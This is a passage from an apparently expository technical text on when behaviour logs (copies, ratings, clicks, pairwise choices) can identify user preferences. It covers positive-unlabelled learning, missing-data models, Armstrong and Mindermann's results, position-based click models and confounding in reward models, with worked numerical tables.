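Suppose users copy response A 12% of the time and response B 20% of the time. In ImplicitRM's behaviour model, the copy rate equals the satisfaction rate multiplied by the readiness of satisfied users to copy. Many pairs of numbers have the right product:

| Explanation | A: satisfaction × readiness | B: satisfaction × readiness | More satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|
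| Satisfied users copy B far more readily | 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 | 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 | A |
| Readiness is the same for both | 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 | 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 | B |
| Every satisfied user copies | 0.12 × 1 = 0.12 | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 | B |

After a million views of each response, the developer would know the copy rates almost exactly, but all three explanations would still fit. The log only rules out satisfaction rates below the copy rates, so A could satisfy anywhere from 12% to 100% of its users, and B anywhere from 20% to 100%.

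Machine-learning researchers studied this problem, which they call positive-unlabelled learning, long before anyone trained reward models on copies. In such data, some positive cases are labelled and all other cases are unlabelled. Medical records, for example, list the patients whom doctors have diagnosed with diabetes, but a patient without a diagnosis may also have it. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) writes the chance of a label as s(x) = e(x)y(x), where y(x) is the chance that a case with features x is positive and e(x) is the chance that a positive case gets a label. Since the data determine only s(x), the paper calls separating the two factors "clearly impossible in general".

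A good fit to the data therefore doesn't show which model is correct. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, point out that a model in which every positive case gets a label explains the data perfectly, although it is not the solution they want. Their algorithm avoids this solution by slightly lowering the estimated chance of a label in every round of training. This adjustment reflects the researchers' expectations, since the data would be equally compatible with leaving it out.

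### Assumptions that would separate the factors

The simplest assumption is that satisfied users are equally ready to copy every response. Satisfaction is then proportional to the copy rate, so B satisfies five users for every three that A satisfies. No log of copies could disprove this assumption, because any set of copy rates is compatible with a shared readiness at least as high as the highest rate. The assumption also doesn't determine how many users are satisfied. As *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains, missing labels can mean either that few cases are positive or that positive cases rarely get a label.

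A developer can work out users' readiness to copy from a kind of response known to satisfy everyone. If users copy it 40% of the time, their readiness for that kind is 40%. If the same readiness applies to A and B, then A satisfies 30% of its users and B satisfies 50%. Bekker and Davis give the example of finding commercial web pages, where any page with a "buy" button is certain to be commercial. When readiness varies, their argument requires a certain case at every level of readiness, although they expect that some similarity between levels could make up for missing cases. A log could contradict the assumption that a response satisfies everyone, if users copied another response with the same readiness more often, but it could not confirm the assumption.

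The developer could also use a variable that affects copying but not satisfaction, such as the size of the copy button. Suppose the developer varies the size at random, and a larger button raises A's copy rate from 12% to 30%. Readiness must have risen by a factor of 2.5, and at least 30% of users must have been satisfied. But the satisfaction rate could be 30%, with readiness rising from 0.4 to 1, or 80%, with readiness rising from 0.15 to 0.375. The developer can therefore work out the satisfaction rate only if one version of the button makes every satisfied user copy, or if readiness under one version is known from some other source. Randomisation ensures that similar users see both buttons, but the developer cannot tell from the copies whether the larger button left satisfaction unchanged or made every satisfied user copy.

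Bekker and Davis rely on features that affect whether a case is positive but not whether a positive case gets a label. Among responses for which satisfied users are equally ready to give feedback, the developer can use such features to learn relative satisfaction, but still needs a case where satisfaction is certain to find its absolute level.

The last option is to assume a mathematical form for both factors. Furmańczyk and colleagues proved that if satisfaction and readiness are both logistic functions of the features, the copy rates across all possible features determine the two curves, but not which one is satisfaction and which is readiness. In the first row of the table, swapping the curves would give A a satisfaction rate of 15% and B one of 80%. The copy rates would still be 12% and 20%, but B would look far better than A.

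Furmańczyk and colleagues choose between the two versions by assuming that the curve for positive cases has the larger coefficients, measured for instance by the sum of their absolute values. This rule can fail. If a single feature is 0 for A and 1 for B, the coefficients in the first row of the table sum to 3.9 for satisfaction and 4.9 for readiness, so the rule would lead them to label readiness as satisfaction. ImplicitRM's training losses have the same symmetry, since swapping the predictions of its two networks swaps the losses.

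A developer can partly check the logistic form, because some patterns of copy rates don't match any product of two logistic curves. A good fit doesn't confirm it, since factors of a different shape could have the same product. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) also uses the double logistic model and acknowledges that needing a specific formula is a limitation.

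### Every model of missing ratings has a counterpart

Explicit ratings include dislikes, which removes the product problem. But it remains unclear whether ratings are missing at random, meaning that missing ratings resemble recorded ones with the same features, or missing not at random. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that an incomplete dataset alone cannot show which is true. For every missing-not-at-random model fitted to the data, some missing-at-random model fits the observed data exactly as well.

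Their construction splits a fitted model into a part that describes the recorded answers, including who gave them, and a part that describes the missing answers. It keeps the first part and replaces the second. For example, in the second explanation of the code-and-chat log from the first section, chat satisfied 400 of its 1,000 users, including 64 of the 100 who rated it. The model therefore implies that 336 of the 900 users who didn't rate it, or 37%, were satisfied. The log contains no evidence about that percentage. The counterpart replaces it with 64%, the share among users who rated. This raises the number of satisfied users who didn't rate to 576 and the total to 640, which matches the first explanation of the log.

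A missing-not-at-random model's good fit is therefore no evidence that ratings are missing not at random. Statistical tests can compare such a model with a missing-at-random one, but Molenberghs and colleagues stress that the results depend on the form assumed for the missing-not-at-random model. More decisive evidence has to come from outside the log, as it did in Marlin and colleagues' study of radio listeners.

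Molenberghs and colleagues applied their result to a survey taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents answered "don't know" when asked whether they supported independence, whether they would vote, or both. Several models of who answered "don't know" reproduced the observed counts exactly but filled in the missing answers very differently.

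### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a similar result for everything a person does, rather than for single actions such as copying and rating. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer tries to work out the reward function. The observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

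Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Consider a user who always picks the more flattering of two answers. The user may want flattery and choose well, want criticism and always choose badly, or have no preference and pick by habit. An assistant can predict the next choice without knowing which explanation is right, but it needs to know in order to give the user what they want, because the first explanation calls for more flattery and the second for more criticism.

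Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to compute it, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the behaviour. But a short addition to a program for the behaviour produces an absurd explanation, which is therefore close to the simplest possible. One such explanation gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do and a planner that maximises immediate reward. Another gives them no preferences and a planner that is pure habit. Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, because reversing both the reward function and the planner takes only a few more symbols. For example, the explanation that a user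 wants criticism and always chooses badly is about as simple as the explanation that they want flattery and choose well.

The argument has weak points, some of which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. Program length depends on the programming language, and the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. They answer that such a language would be contrived, and they restrict the result to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. This seems fair, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

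The claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by describing how much a realistic account of human bias would have to include, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity might not favour the absurd explanations, but it still would not distinguish the sensible explanation from its reversal.

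A more practical objection is that people infer one another's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, which they call normative assumptions, and that people could not have learned these from observation alone. But if a few shared assumptions are enough for people, a few might be enough for a machine, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find a minimal set. They see promise in starting with a planner that is rational apart from random errors and then adapting it to a person's systematic mistakes. Their theorems also cover only behaviour. Evidence about how people reach decisions, such as what they looked at before choosing, might make some planners more credible than others, although interpreting it would take assumptions too.

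Reward modeling avoids the problem by assuming a planner in advance, usually the Bradley–Terry model. Training then yields definite reward gaps, but they are only as reliable as that assumption.

### Reward, attention and defaults

The planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof are deliberately extreme. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion with a modest extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

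log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × reward gap.

The reward gap is the difference in value that a person would find between the responses after considering everything relevant. Attention measures how strongly this gap affects the choice and is never negative. The default covers influences unrelated to the gap, such as the order or format of the responses. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no default and uses the same attention for every comparison.

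Suppose users choose A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | Default | Attention | Reward gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is somewhat better, and users notice | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 0 | 0.25 | 4 |
| The responses are equally good, and users like A's format | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is better, but A's format outweighs the difference | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |

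Xing's Proposition 3 extends this to any number of responses. For any rewards and any levels of attention, setting the default for each pair to the observed log-odds minus attention times the reward gap reproduces every choice probability.

If the developer could rule out defaults, only the first two rows would remain. The developer would then know that A is better but not by how much. More generally, Xing proves that without defaults, any rewards that agree with the majority in every comparison can fit the data. Showing responses in random order cancels out a preference for whichever comes first, but not a preference for a confident tone or a familiar format. If attention is constant and such a preference adds a fixed amount to a response's appeal, the Bradley–Terry model will fit perfectly, but its reward estimates will include that amount.

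An even split in users' preferences is also ambiguous. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Two pieces of code may split users evenly because they are equally good, or because one has a security flaw that few users notice. A Bradley–Terry model gives the two pieces nearly equal rewards in both cases.

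More labels can make up for low attention if there are no defaults and the developer knows the level of attention. Suppose the reward gap is either 1 or −1. By Xing's lower bound, telling which it is with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1. If attention and the size of the gap are both unknown, more labels cannot separate them, because doubling the gap and halving attention leaves the probability of every label unchanged. The developer can learn only the product of the two.

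### Biased users in another environment

Xing's model treats each comparison in isolation, but real users also learn from experience. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that one simple bias does not show even in how users' choices change over time.

In the model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed chance of success. Suppose the options are four kinds of coding help that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time. The user recognises 75% of successes and mistakes 15% of failures for successes. The first option therefore seems to succeed 0.75 × 20% + 0.15 × 80% = 27% of the time, and the others seem to succeed 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. Suppose a second user is unbiased and is in an environment where these apparent rates are the true ones. An observer sees which options each user chooses but not whether those choices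 succeed.

By Theorem 4.3, the two users are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, provided they start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. The rule in the paper is Thompson sampling, in which the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest. The proof starts with the first choice, when the users have the same beliefs and so are equally likely to choose any given option. For any option, both users have the same chance of perceiving a success after choosing it, so they are equally likely to reach any given new set of beliefs. The same reasoning applies to every later choice.

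Therefore, no method that uses only the choices can tell the users apart better than chance. In simulations, trained classifiers and the best possible decision rule were both right about 50% of the time.

The bias in this example is fairly harmless, since the best option still seems best. But the theorem also covers a user who recognises only 30% of successes and mistakes 80% of failures for successes. This user sees an option that succeeds 60% of the time as succeeding 50% of the time, and one that succeeds 20% of the time as succeeding 70% of the time. The user gradually comes to favour the worse option, and an observer who trusts the user's choices would conclude that it is the better one.

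The result depends on the observer not knowing the environment. A developer who could run the code and see how often each kind of help worked might tell the two users apart. The theorem also assumes that the bias is fixed, whereas confirmation bias varies: people discount bad outcomes more the more they trust an option. Biechy and colleagues prove that this bias can keep a user on an inferior option forever, and that deliberate interventions can reveal it under certain conditions. Whether choices alone could reveal it is still an open question.

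### Equal fit and unequal plausibility

These proofs show that rival behaviour models can fit the data equally well, but not that the models are equally believable. Hardly anyone would accept that a user who always picks flattering answers wants nothing, even though no choice the user makes could refute that claim. Knowledge from outside the log can favour one model over another, and outcomes can sometimes test that knowledge.

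The Slovenian plebiscite was such a case. The missing-at-random models estimated that about 89% of respondents would turn out and vote for independence, while an earlier missing-not-at-random model had estimated 78%. The result was 88.5%, which Molenberghs and colleagues take as support for using missing-at-random models as the main analysis. But one plebiscite is weak evidence for a general rule, and most of Marlin and colleagues' radio listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. Whether missing answers resemble recorded ones probably depends on why people leave them out, and a person who is undecided about independence has a different reason from a listener who doesn't bother to rate a dull song.

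Outside knowledge can help with copies too, because the log narrows down what the developer needs to know. If users copy A 12% of the time and B 20% of the time, A is more satisfying than B only if satisfied users are less than 60% as likely to copy A as to copy B. That is easy to believe if A is a friendly reply and B is a factual answer, but much harder to believe if both are short pieces of code that users asked for to paste into a program.

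## When do clicks reveal relevance?

Researchers who study search ranking have worked out in unusual detail when behaviour can reveal preferences. A click on a search result, like a user's decision to copy a chatbot's response, depends on the product of two hidden factors: whether the user looked at the result and whether it was relevant. But a search engine records the result's position on the page, which strongly affects whether users look at it, and sometimes shows the same result at different positions. Under certain conditions, this variation is enough to separate the two factors.

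### The position-based model and its correction

The usual starting point is the position-based model, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, consider still relevant because it is both simple and effective. In this model,

P(click) = examination probability of the rank × relevance of the document.

Relevance here means the probability that a user who makes the query finds the document attractive. The model assumes that whether a user examines a document depends only on its rank, and that relevance depends only on the query and the document.

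The word "examination" need not be taken literally. *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* (2025) points out that a model in which users examine every result equally but trust some positions more can give the same click probabilities as one in which examination varies by position. This ambiguity does not affect ranking, because the estimated relevance is the same in both cases.

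*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) applied IPS to this model by weighting each click by one over the examination probability of its rank. It scores a ranking by adding up the ranks of its relevant results, so lower totals are better. Suppose documents A and B are both relevant. The search engine showed A at rank 1, which every user examines, and B at rank 4, which a quarter of users examine. A new ranking would put B first and A second, so its true total is 1 + 2 = 3. Three quarters of users click only A, which gives an estimate of 2/1 = 2. The rest click both, which gives 2/1 + 1/0.25 = 6. The average estimate is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3, which equals the true total.

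The examination probabilities must meet the usual IPS conditions, except that they need to be above zero only for relevant results. Unclicked results add nothing to the estimate, so developers don't have to guess whether users disliked them or never saw them.

Users also click irrelevant results by mistake. Joachims and colleagues prove that these clicks bias the estimated totals but, on average, leave the order of competing rankers unchanged. Any two rankings of the same documents use the same set of ranks, so mistaken clicks add the same amount to both totals. The argument assumes that users who examine a result click relevant ones more often than irrelevant ones, at rates that don't depend on the rank. The argument fails if trust in the search engine makes users click irrelevant results more readily at the top of the page.

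The method needs only the ratios between examination probabilities, which Joachims and colleagues measured by randomly swapping the top result with lower ones. Without such an experiment, developers have to estimate both examination and relevance from the same log.

### Two-tower models and the shift problem

Many companies, including Airbnb and Yandex, do this with a two-tower model, which consists of two neural networks. The relevance tower scores a document from its content and the query, and the bias tower scores the effect of its position. In the common additive version, the model adds the two scores to predict clicks:

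P(click) = σ(position effect + relevance).

Developers train both towers together on clicks, then use only the relevance tower to rank results.

This model differs from the position-based one because position changes the log-odds of a click by a fixed amount instead of multiplying its probability. Suppose users click a document 90% of the time at rank 1. If moving it to rank 2 halves the probability of a click, they click it 45% of the time there. If the move halves the odds, they click it 82% of the time. For a document that users click 10% of the time at rank 1, the two predictions are almost the same, at 5% and 5.3%. A log with popular documents at several ranks can therefore show which model fits better.

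Without such variation, even a correct two-tower model cannot separate position from relevance, as Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show with two documents. Suppose the search engine always shows A at rank 1, where users click it 50% of the time, and B at rank 2, where they click it 27% of the time. The log-odds are 0 and −1. If the effect of rank 1 is set to zero by convention, all of these explanations fit:

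| Explanation | Effect of rank 2 | Relevance of A | Relevance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, and position has no effect | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The documents are equally good | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B is better, but rank 2 hides it | −2 | 0 | 1 |

In general, we can move any constant from the effect of a rank to the relevance of the documents that appear only at that rank without changing any click probability.

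### Linking the ranks

Now suppose that the search engine sometimes shows A at rank 2, and that users click it there 27% of the time. A is the same document at both ranks, so the drop in clicks must come from position. We can therefore conclude that the effect of rank 2 is −1 and that B is exactly as relevant as A, even though B always appears at the same rank.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general condition. Two ranks are linked if some document appears at both for the same query. Under the position-based model, the click probabilities determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the links connect all the ranks, directly or through other ranks. Hager and colleagues apply the same reasoning to additive two-tower models, where relevance is determined up to a common additive constant instead of a scale.

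To see why the condition works, suppose that two sets of relevances and examination probabilities predict the same clicks, but the second set makes one document twice as relevant. The second set must then halve the examination probability of every rank where that document appears. The other documents at those ranks must become twice as relevant to keep their clicks the same, which halves the examination probability wherever they appear, and so on. If the links connect all ranks, every relevance doubles and the order of the documents stays the same. If a group of ranks has no link to the rest, relevances can double in that group alone, which can change the order.

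*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives an example with four documents. The search engine swaps A with B and C with D, but never moves a document between the top two ranks and the bottom two.

| Rank | First ranking: document and click rate | Second ranking: document and click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 90% | B, 80% |
| 2 | B, 64% | A, 72% |
| 3 | C, 40% | D, 20% |
| 4 | D, 5% | C, 10% |

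If users always examine rank 1, A's relevance is 0.9, B's is 0.8, and C is twice as relevant as D. But C's relevance could be anywhere from 0.4 (if users always examine rank 3) to 1 (if they examine it 40% of the time), so we cannot tell from the log whether C should rank above A. Showing C or D in either of the top two ranks would settle the question, given enough clicks to measure the result.

Chen and colleagues tested the condition on simulated clicks at ten ranks that formed two unconnected groups. Three common training methods predicted click probabilities almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates had correlations of only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83 with true relevance, and more clicks didn't help. After the researchers added one document placement that linked the groups, the correlations rose to between 0.98 and 1. They also tried assuming, without collecting new data, that two similar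 ranks in different groups have the same examination probability. This raised the correlation to 0.975 for all three methods, but the error grows with the true difference between the two probabilities, which cannot be determined from the log.

A simple program that lists where each document appeared can show developers whether the ranks are connected. However, links based on few clicks are imprecise. By Chen and colleagues' formula for sampling error, a document with click rates of 5% at one rank and 1% at another needs about 47 times as many views to give an equally precise link as a document with rates of 50% and 40%. The program also doesn't show why a document moved. If the search engine promoted a page because a news event had made it more relevant, the model would attribute the page's extra clicks to position. Random swaps avoid this problem because they don't depend on relevance.

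The condition becomes harder to meet as the behaviour model becomes more realistic. Clicks depend on more than rank, so developers may add bias factors such as the type of result or the user's device. Each combination of factors then needs links to the others. In TianGong-ST, a large log of real searches, Chen and colleagues found that the ranks were connected when position was the only bias factor. When they added two codes for the type of result, the log split into 2,900 unconnected groups. Making a behaviour model more believable can therefore leave the log unable to determine its parameters.

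ImplicitRM, the method for learning from copies, is close to the extreme case because its readiness network can give every text a different readiness to copy. In effect, each text then has its own bias factor, with no link to any other text's, so copies reveal only a product.

### Similar documents in place of identical ones

Most two-tower models calculate relevance from features, such as how well a document's words match the query, rather than learning a separate number for each document. Hager and colleagues prove that using features can make swaps unnecessary. Two ranks are linked if documents with overlapping features appear at them. If these links connect all the ranks and relevance is a continuous function of the features, the clicks approximately determine relevance, up to a common constant.

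Suppose two pages have nearly the same features, but one appears at rank 1 and the other at rank 2. A continuous relevance function must give them nearly the same score, so most of the difference in clicks must come from position. Such pairs can occur even if the search engine never changes its ranking for a given query, because the best result for one query may resemble the third-best result for another.

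Clicks reveal more about relevance when relevance can change only slowly with the features. Suppose relevance can change by at most L per unit of distance between feature vectors. Then the constants that could move between position and relevance at two linked ranks differ by at most 2L times the distance between the closest pages. For pages 0.1 apart, this bound is 0.2 if L is 1 and 2 if L is 10. A difference of 2 is as large as the gap between the first and last explanations in the table for A and B.

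Overlap is harder to check than swaps. It shrinks as developers record more features, and Hager and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. They suggest using fewer features or simpler networks, since a deep network can give very different scores to similar documents.

Continuity is an assumption about users as well as about the network. Developers can check whether clicks change smoothly with features among documents at one rank. But if relevance jumped between documents at rank 1 and documents with similar features at rank 2, the jump would be indistinguishable from an effect of position. This could easily happen if the ranker that produced the log used information that the new model lacks.

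### When the logging policy matters

In earlier experiments, two-tower models trained on clicks from better rankers produced worse rankings. Hager and colleagues wanted to explain this pattern, which is worrying because companies are always trying to improve the rankers that collect their data. One proposed explanation was that the logging policy, the system that chose what users saw, acts as a confounder by putting relevant documents at the top.

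The logging policy provably adds no bias if the clicks determine the model's parameters and the model can match the true click probabilities. During training, each combination of document and rank counts in proportion to how often the policy showed it. If the model can match every click probability, doing so minimises the loss whatever those proportions are. Otherwise, it must trade errors on some combinations against errors on others, and the policy then affects the result.

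Suppose a query has two pages with identical recorded features, one current and one outdated. Users click the current page 73% of the time and the outdated one 27% of the time, wherever they appear, so position has no effect. The logging policy ranks the pages using their dates, but the two-tower model doesn't have access to the dates, so it gives both pages the same relevance. It then wrongly attributes any difference in clicks between the ranks to position.

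| How often the current page is first | Click rate at rank 1 | Click rate at rank 2 | Estimated effect of rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 62% | 38% | −0.94 |
| 100% | 73% | 27% | −2 |

The better the logging policy, the more the model overestimates the effect of position. It then overrates other documents that usually appear at rank 2, because it overcorrects for the clicks they lost by appearing there.

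Hager and colleagues confirmed both results in simulations based on MSLR30K, a dataset of queries and documents from the Bing search engine. They generated a million user sessions in which clicks followed a two-tower model, and varied the share of sessions with randomly ordered results. When the trained model had the right form, the feature-based versions recovered the true position effects even if the ranking never varied. A version with a separate relevance number for each document recovered them only when some sessions had randomly ordered results.

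The next three tests used models that were wrong in different ways. In the first, the model assumed a linear relationship between features and relevance when the true one was nonlinear. In the second, the model had only 100 of the 136 features that the logging policy used. In the third, the policy sorted documents by experts' relevance labels, which the features cannot fully predict. All three models estimated the position effects wrongly, and the errors grew as the rankings became less random. A policy that put the best documents at the bottom distorted the estimates just as strongly. The distortion therefore comes from the correlation between the model's errors and the placement of documents, whether the ranking is good or bad.

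The third test also helps explain the earlier experiments, which sorted documents by expert labels to imitate a good ranker. When Hager and colleagues replaced that policy with a neural network trained on the labels, the logging policy had a much smaller effect on ranking quality, so part of the worrying pattern came from the design of the simulations. Real companies can still have the same problem, for instance if nobody recorded an old business rule that promoted certain products.

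Their remedy is to weight each observation by one over the probability that the policy showed that document at that rank. This is a form of IPS that corrects for uneven placement, not uneven examination. In the second row of the table, the usual placements would get a weight of 1/0.75 and the unusual ones 1/0.25. Each page would then count equally at both ranks, and the estimated position effect would return to zero. In the simulations, weighting gave the same estimates at every level of randomness above zero, though they remained slightly wrong because the models still had the wrong form. Weighting did nothing when the ranking never varied, because there was no overlap.

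Hager and colleagues also advise developers to monitor whether errors in predicted clicks correlate with the logging policy. In the example, this check works if the current page is first 75% of the time, because users click it more often than the model predicts at either rank. But the estimate is furthest from the truth when the page is always first, and the check fails there because the model predicts both click rates exactly, leaving no errors to detect.

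The simulated users always clicked as a two-tower model predicts, and the researchers left other user behaviour to future work. The simulations therefore show what happens when the relevance part of the model is wrong, but not when position and relevance combine in some other way.

### Which behaviour can an unbiased method correct?

Most research on this subject starts with a model of how users click and then derives an unbiased method for it. Oosterhuis instead starts with the existing methods and asks for which kinds of user behaviour they could be unbiased.

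One large family, called counterfactual estimation, turns each click or non-click into a number and averages the numbers. The numbers may depend on how the search engine displayed the document, but not on its relevance, which is what the method is trying to find. IPS belongs to this family: a click counts as one over the examination probability, and a non-click as zero. For any one kind of display, there are only two possible numbers, so the expected average rises in a straight line with the click probability. It can equal relevance only if

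P(click) = α × relevance + β,

where α and β depend on the display but not on the document's relevance. Such a relationship is called affine. Oosterhuis proves that this condition is necessary for an unbiased estimate whenever a document always appears in the same way, and therefore whenever developers have no control over the logging policy. More data cannot help, because an estimator in this family converges to the right value only if it is unbiased.

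The position-based model satisfies the condition, with β equal to zero. A positive β can represent users who click a top result because they trust the search engine, whether or not the result is relevant. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, for example, a document with relevance 0.5 gets clicks 40% of the time. Counting each click as (1 − 0.1)/0.6 = 1.5 and each non-click as −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17 gives an average of 0.5, which is the document's relevance.

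When a user compares all the results before choosing one, click probability does not rise in a straight line with relevance. In the Plackett–Luce model, a standard model of choice from economics, the probability of choosing a result is its relevance divided by the total relevance of all results on the page. If the other results have a total relevance of 1, raising a result's relevance from 0 to 0.5 raises its click probability from 0 to 33%, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 17 percentage points. No fixed pair of numbers for clicks and non-clicks can correct for this curve.

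Even with this limit, sorting one page's results by their click rates would put them in the right order under the Plackett–Luce model, because clicks on a page are proportional to relevance. The estimated relevances would still be biased. The Bradley–Terry model is the two-item case of Plackett–Luce, with e raised to the power of the reward in place of relevance. Developers avoid the limit when they train reward models on comparisons, because they fit the whole choice model to the data instead of averaging a corrected number for each response.

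The other large family of methods, which includes two-tower models, fits a whole behaviour model. Oosterhuis finds no comparable limit on the behaviour these methods can handle, but their guarantees are weak because other relevance values may fit the data as well as the true ones. Whether they do depends on the model and how the data were collected. Chen, Hager and their colleagues partly answer this question by finding conditions for two simple models.

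A proof of unbiasedness can also be correct but useless. Unbiased LambdaMART, a ranking method, assumes that at each rank the click probability is a fixed multiple of relevance, and the probability of no click is a fixed multiple of irrelevance. Suppose two documents with relevances of 0.2 and 0.8 appear at the same rank. For each document, the probabilities of a click and no click must add up to 1, which is possible only if both multiples are 1. The assumption therefore implies that clicks were never biased at that rank. Oosterhuis notes that the method may still be useful in practice, since its developers reported promising results.

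To represent the remaining uncertainty, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis have since developed a version of the position-based model that gives each relevance and examination probability a distribution of plausible values instead of a single estimate. In tests with simulated clicks on five ranks, the distributions for examination centred on the true values, while a conventional model underestimated examination at the top three ranks. However, they also show that their training objective is greatest when each distribution shrinks to a single best-fitting value, even if other values fit just as well. Stopping training early or adding a term that rewards wider distributions prevents this. The width of the distributions therefore depends partly on choices made in training, and a narrow distribution doesn't prove that the clicks have ruled out the values outside it.

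## What happens to the reward when the behaviour model is wrong?

A wrong behaviour model can still produce a reward that ranks responses correctly. If every user attends to quality half as much as the developer assumed, a Bradley–Terry model halves every reward gap but keeps the responses in the right order. Errors do more harm when they vary between comparisons or correlate with what users see, as they did in click models that estimated the effect of position incorrectly. Such errors can reverse the order of two responses.

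### Aims that shape both prompts and judgements

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) describe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* how users' aims can confound preference data. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. Suppose that experts choose a technical answer over a plain one 80% of the time, and other users 30% of the time. If experts write 90% of the questions about a rare disease, the technical answer wins 75% of the comparisons in the log, which gives a reward gap of 1.1 under a Bradley–Terry model. In a population where one person in five is an expert, the technical answer would win only 40% of the time, a reward gap of −0.4. The gap estimated from the log is correct for the people who ask such questions now but has the wrong sign for the wider population.

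To measure this kind of damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The first group mostly wrote prompts asking for assistance, while the second wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels for how each group would have judged responses to the other's prompts. These labels let the researchers vary how often an annotator's aim matched the type of prompt. A match of 50% means the two are unrelated, and 100% reproduces the original data. Every training set had 30,000 comparisons.

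All three reward models receive the labeller's aim as well as the text. The base model treats the aim as one more input. The multihead model computes a shared summary of the text, then passes it to a separate output for each aim. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the aim from the summary, and training penalises summaries that make this prediction easy. This is meant to stop the reward model from relying on the type of prompt as if it caused the preference.

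The table gives each model's accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a labeller who cares about helpfulness judging responses to a provocative prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Match in training data | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

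At a 100% match, all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases and between 64% and 68% on matched ones. A developer who tested them only on held-out data from the same log would see the higher figures and no sign of a problem. Lowering the match to 50% raised accuracy on mismatched cases by 5 to 10 points. The adversarial model made better use of mismatched examples when there were some, beating the base model by 4.6 points at an 80% match, but it was the worst of the three at 100%, where there were none.

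The experiment recorded every labeller's aim, which most real logs do not. When aims and prompts matched perfectly, the models failed for lack of overlap, which a developer could discover by counting the mismatched cases. Without the recorded aims, the developer could not have counted the mismatched cases, trained a separate output for each aim or known how closely aims and prompts matched.

### Features that usually occur together

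Overlap can also be weak among the features of the responses. In UltraFeedback, scores for truthfulness and for following instructions have a correlation of 0.63, so few comparisons in a log show which quality users value more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated users whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained Bradley–Terry models on 15,000 of these users' choices, without giving the models the scores. They then tested the models on new comparisons with the same correlation as the training data, and separately on conflicting pairs, in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

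| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

At a correlation of 0.6, close to that of the real dataset, accuracy was 67.8% on the first test and 59.7% on the second. Correlation explains the drop on the second test from 64.5%, with uncorrelated features, to 59.7%. It explains only part of the difference between the two tests, because the conflicting pairs in the second were harder even for the model trained on uncorrelated features.

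Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this is weak overlap, not failed identification. If differences in the two features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of pairs that conflict is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π. That is half of the pairs when ρ is 0, 30% when it is 0.6 and 14% when it is 0.9. With unlimited data, a developer would eventually see enough conflicting pairs to learn how users weigh the two features. More data of the same kind can therefore correct this error, though slowly, but it can't correct the errors that uneven attention causes.

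### Uneven attention

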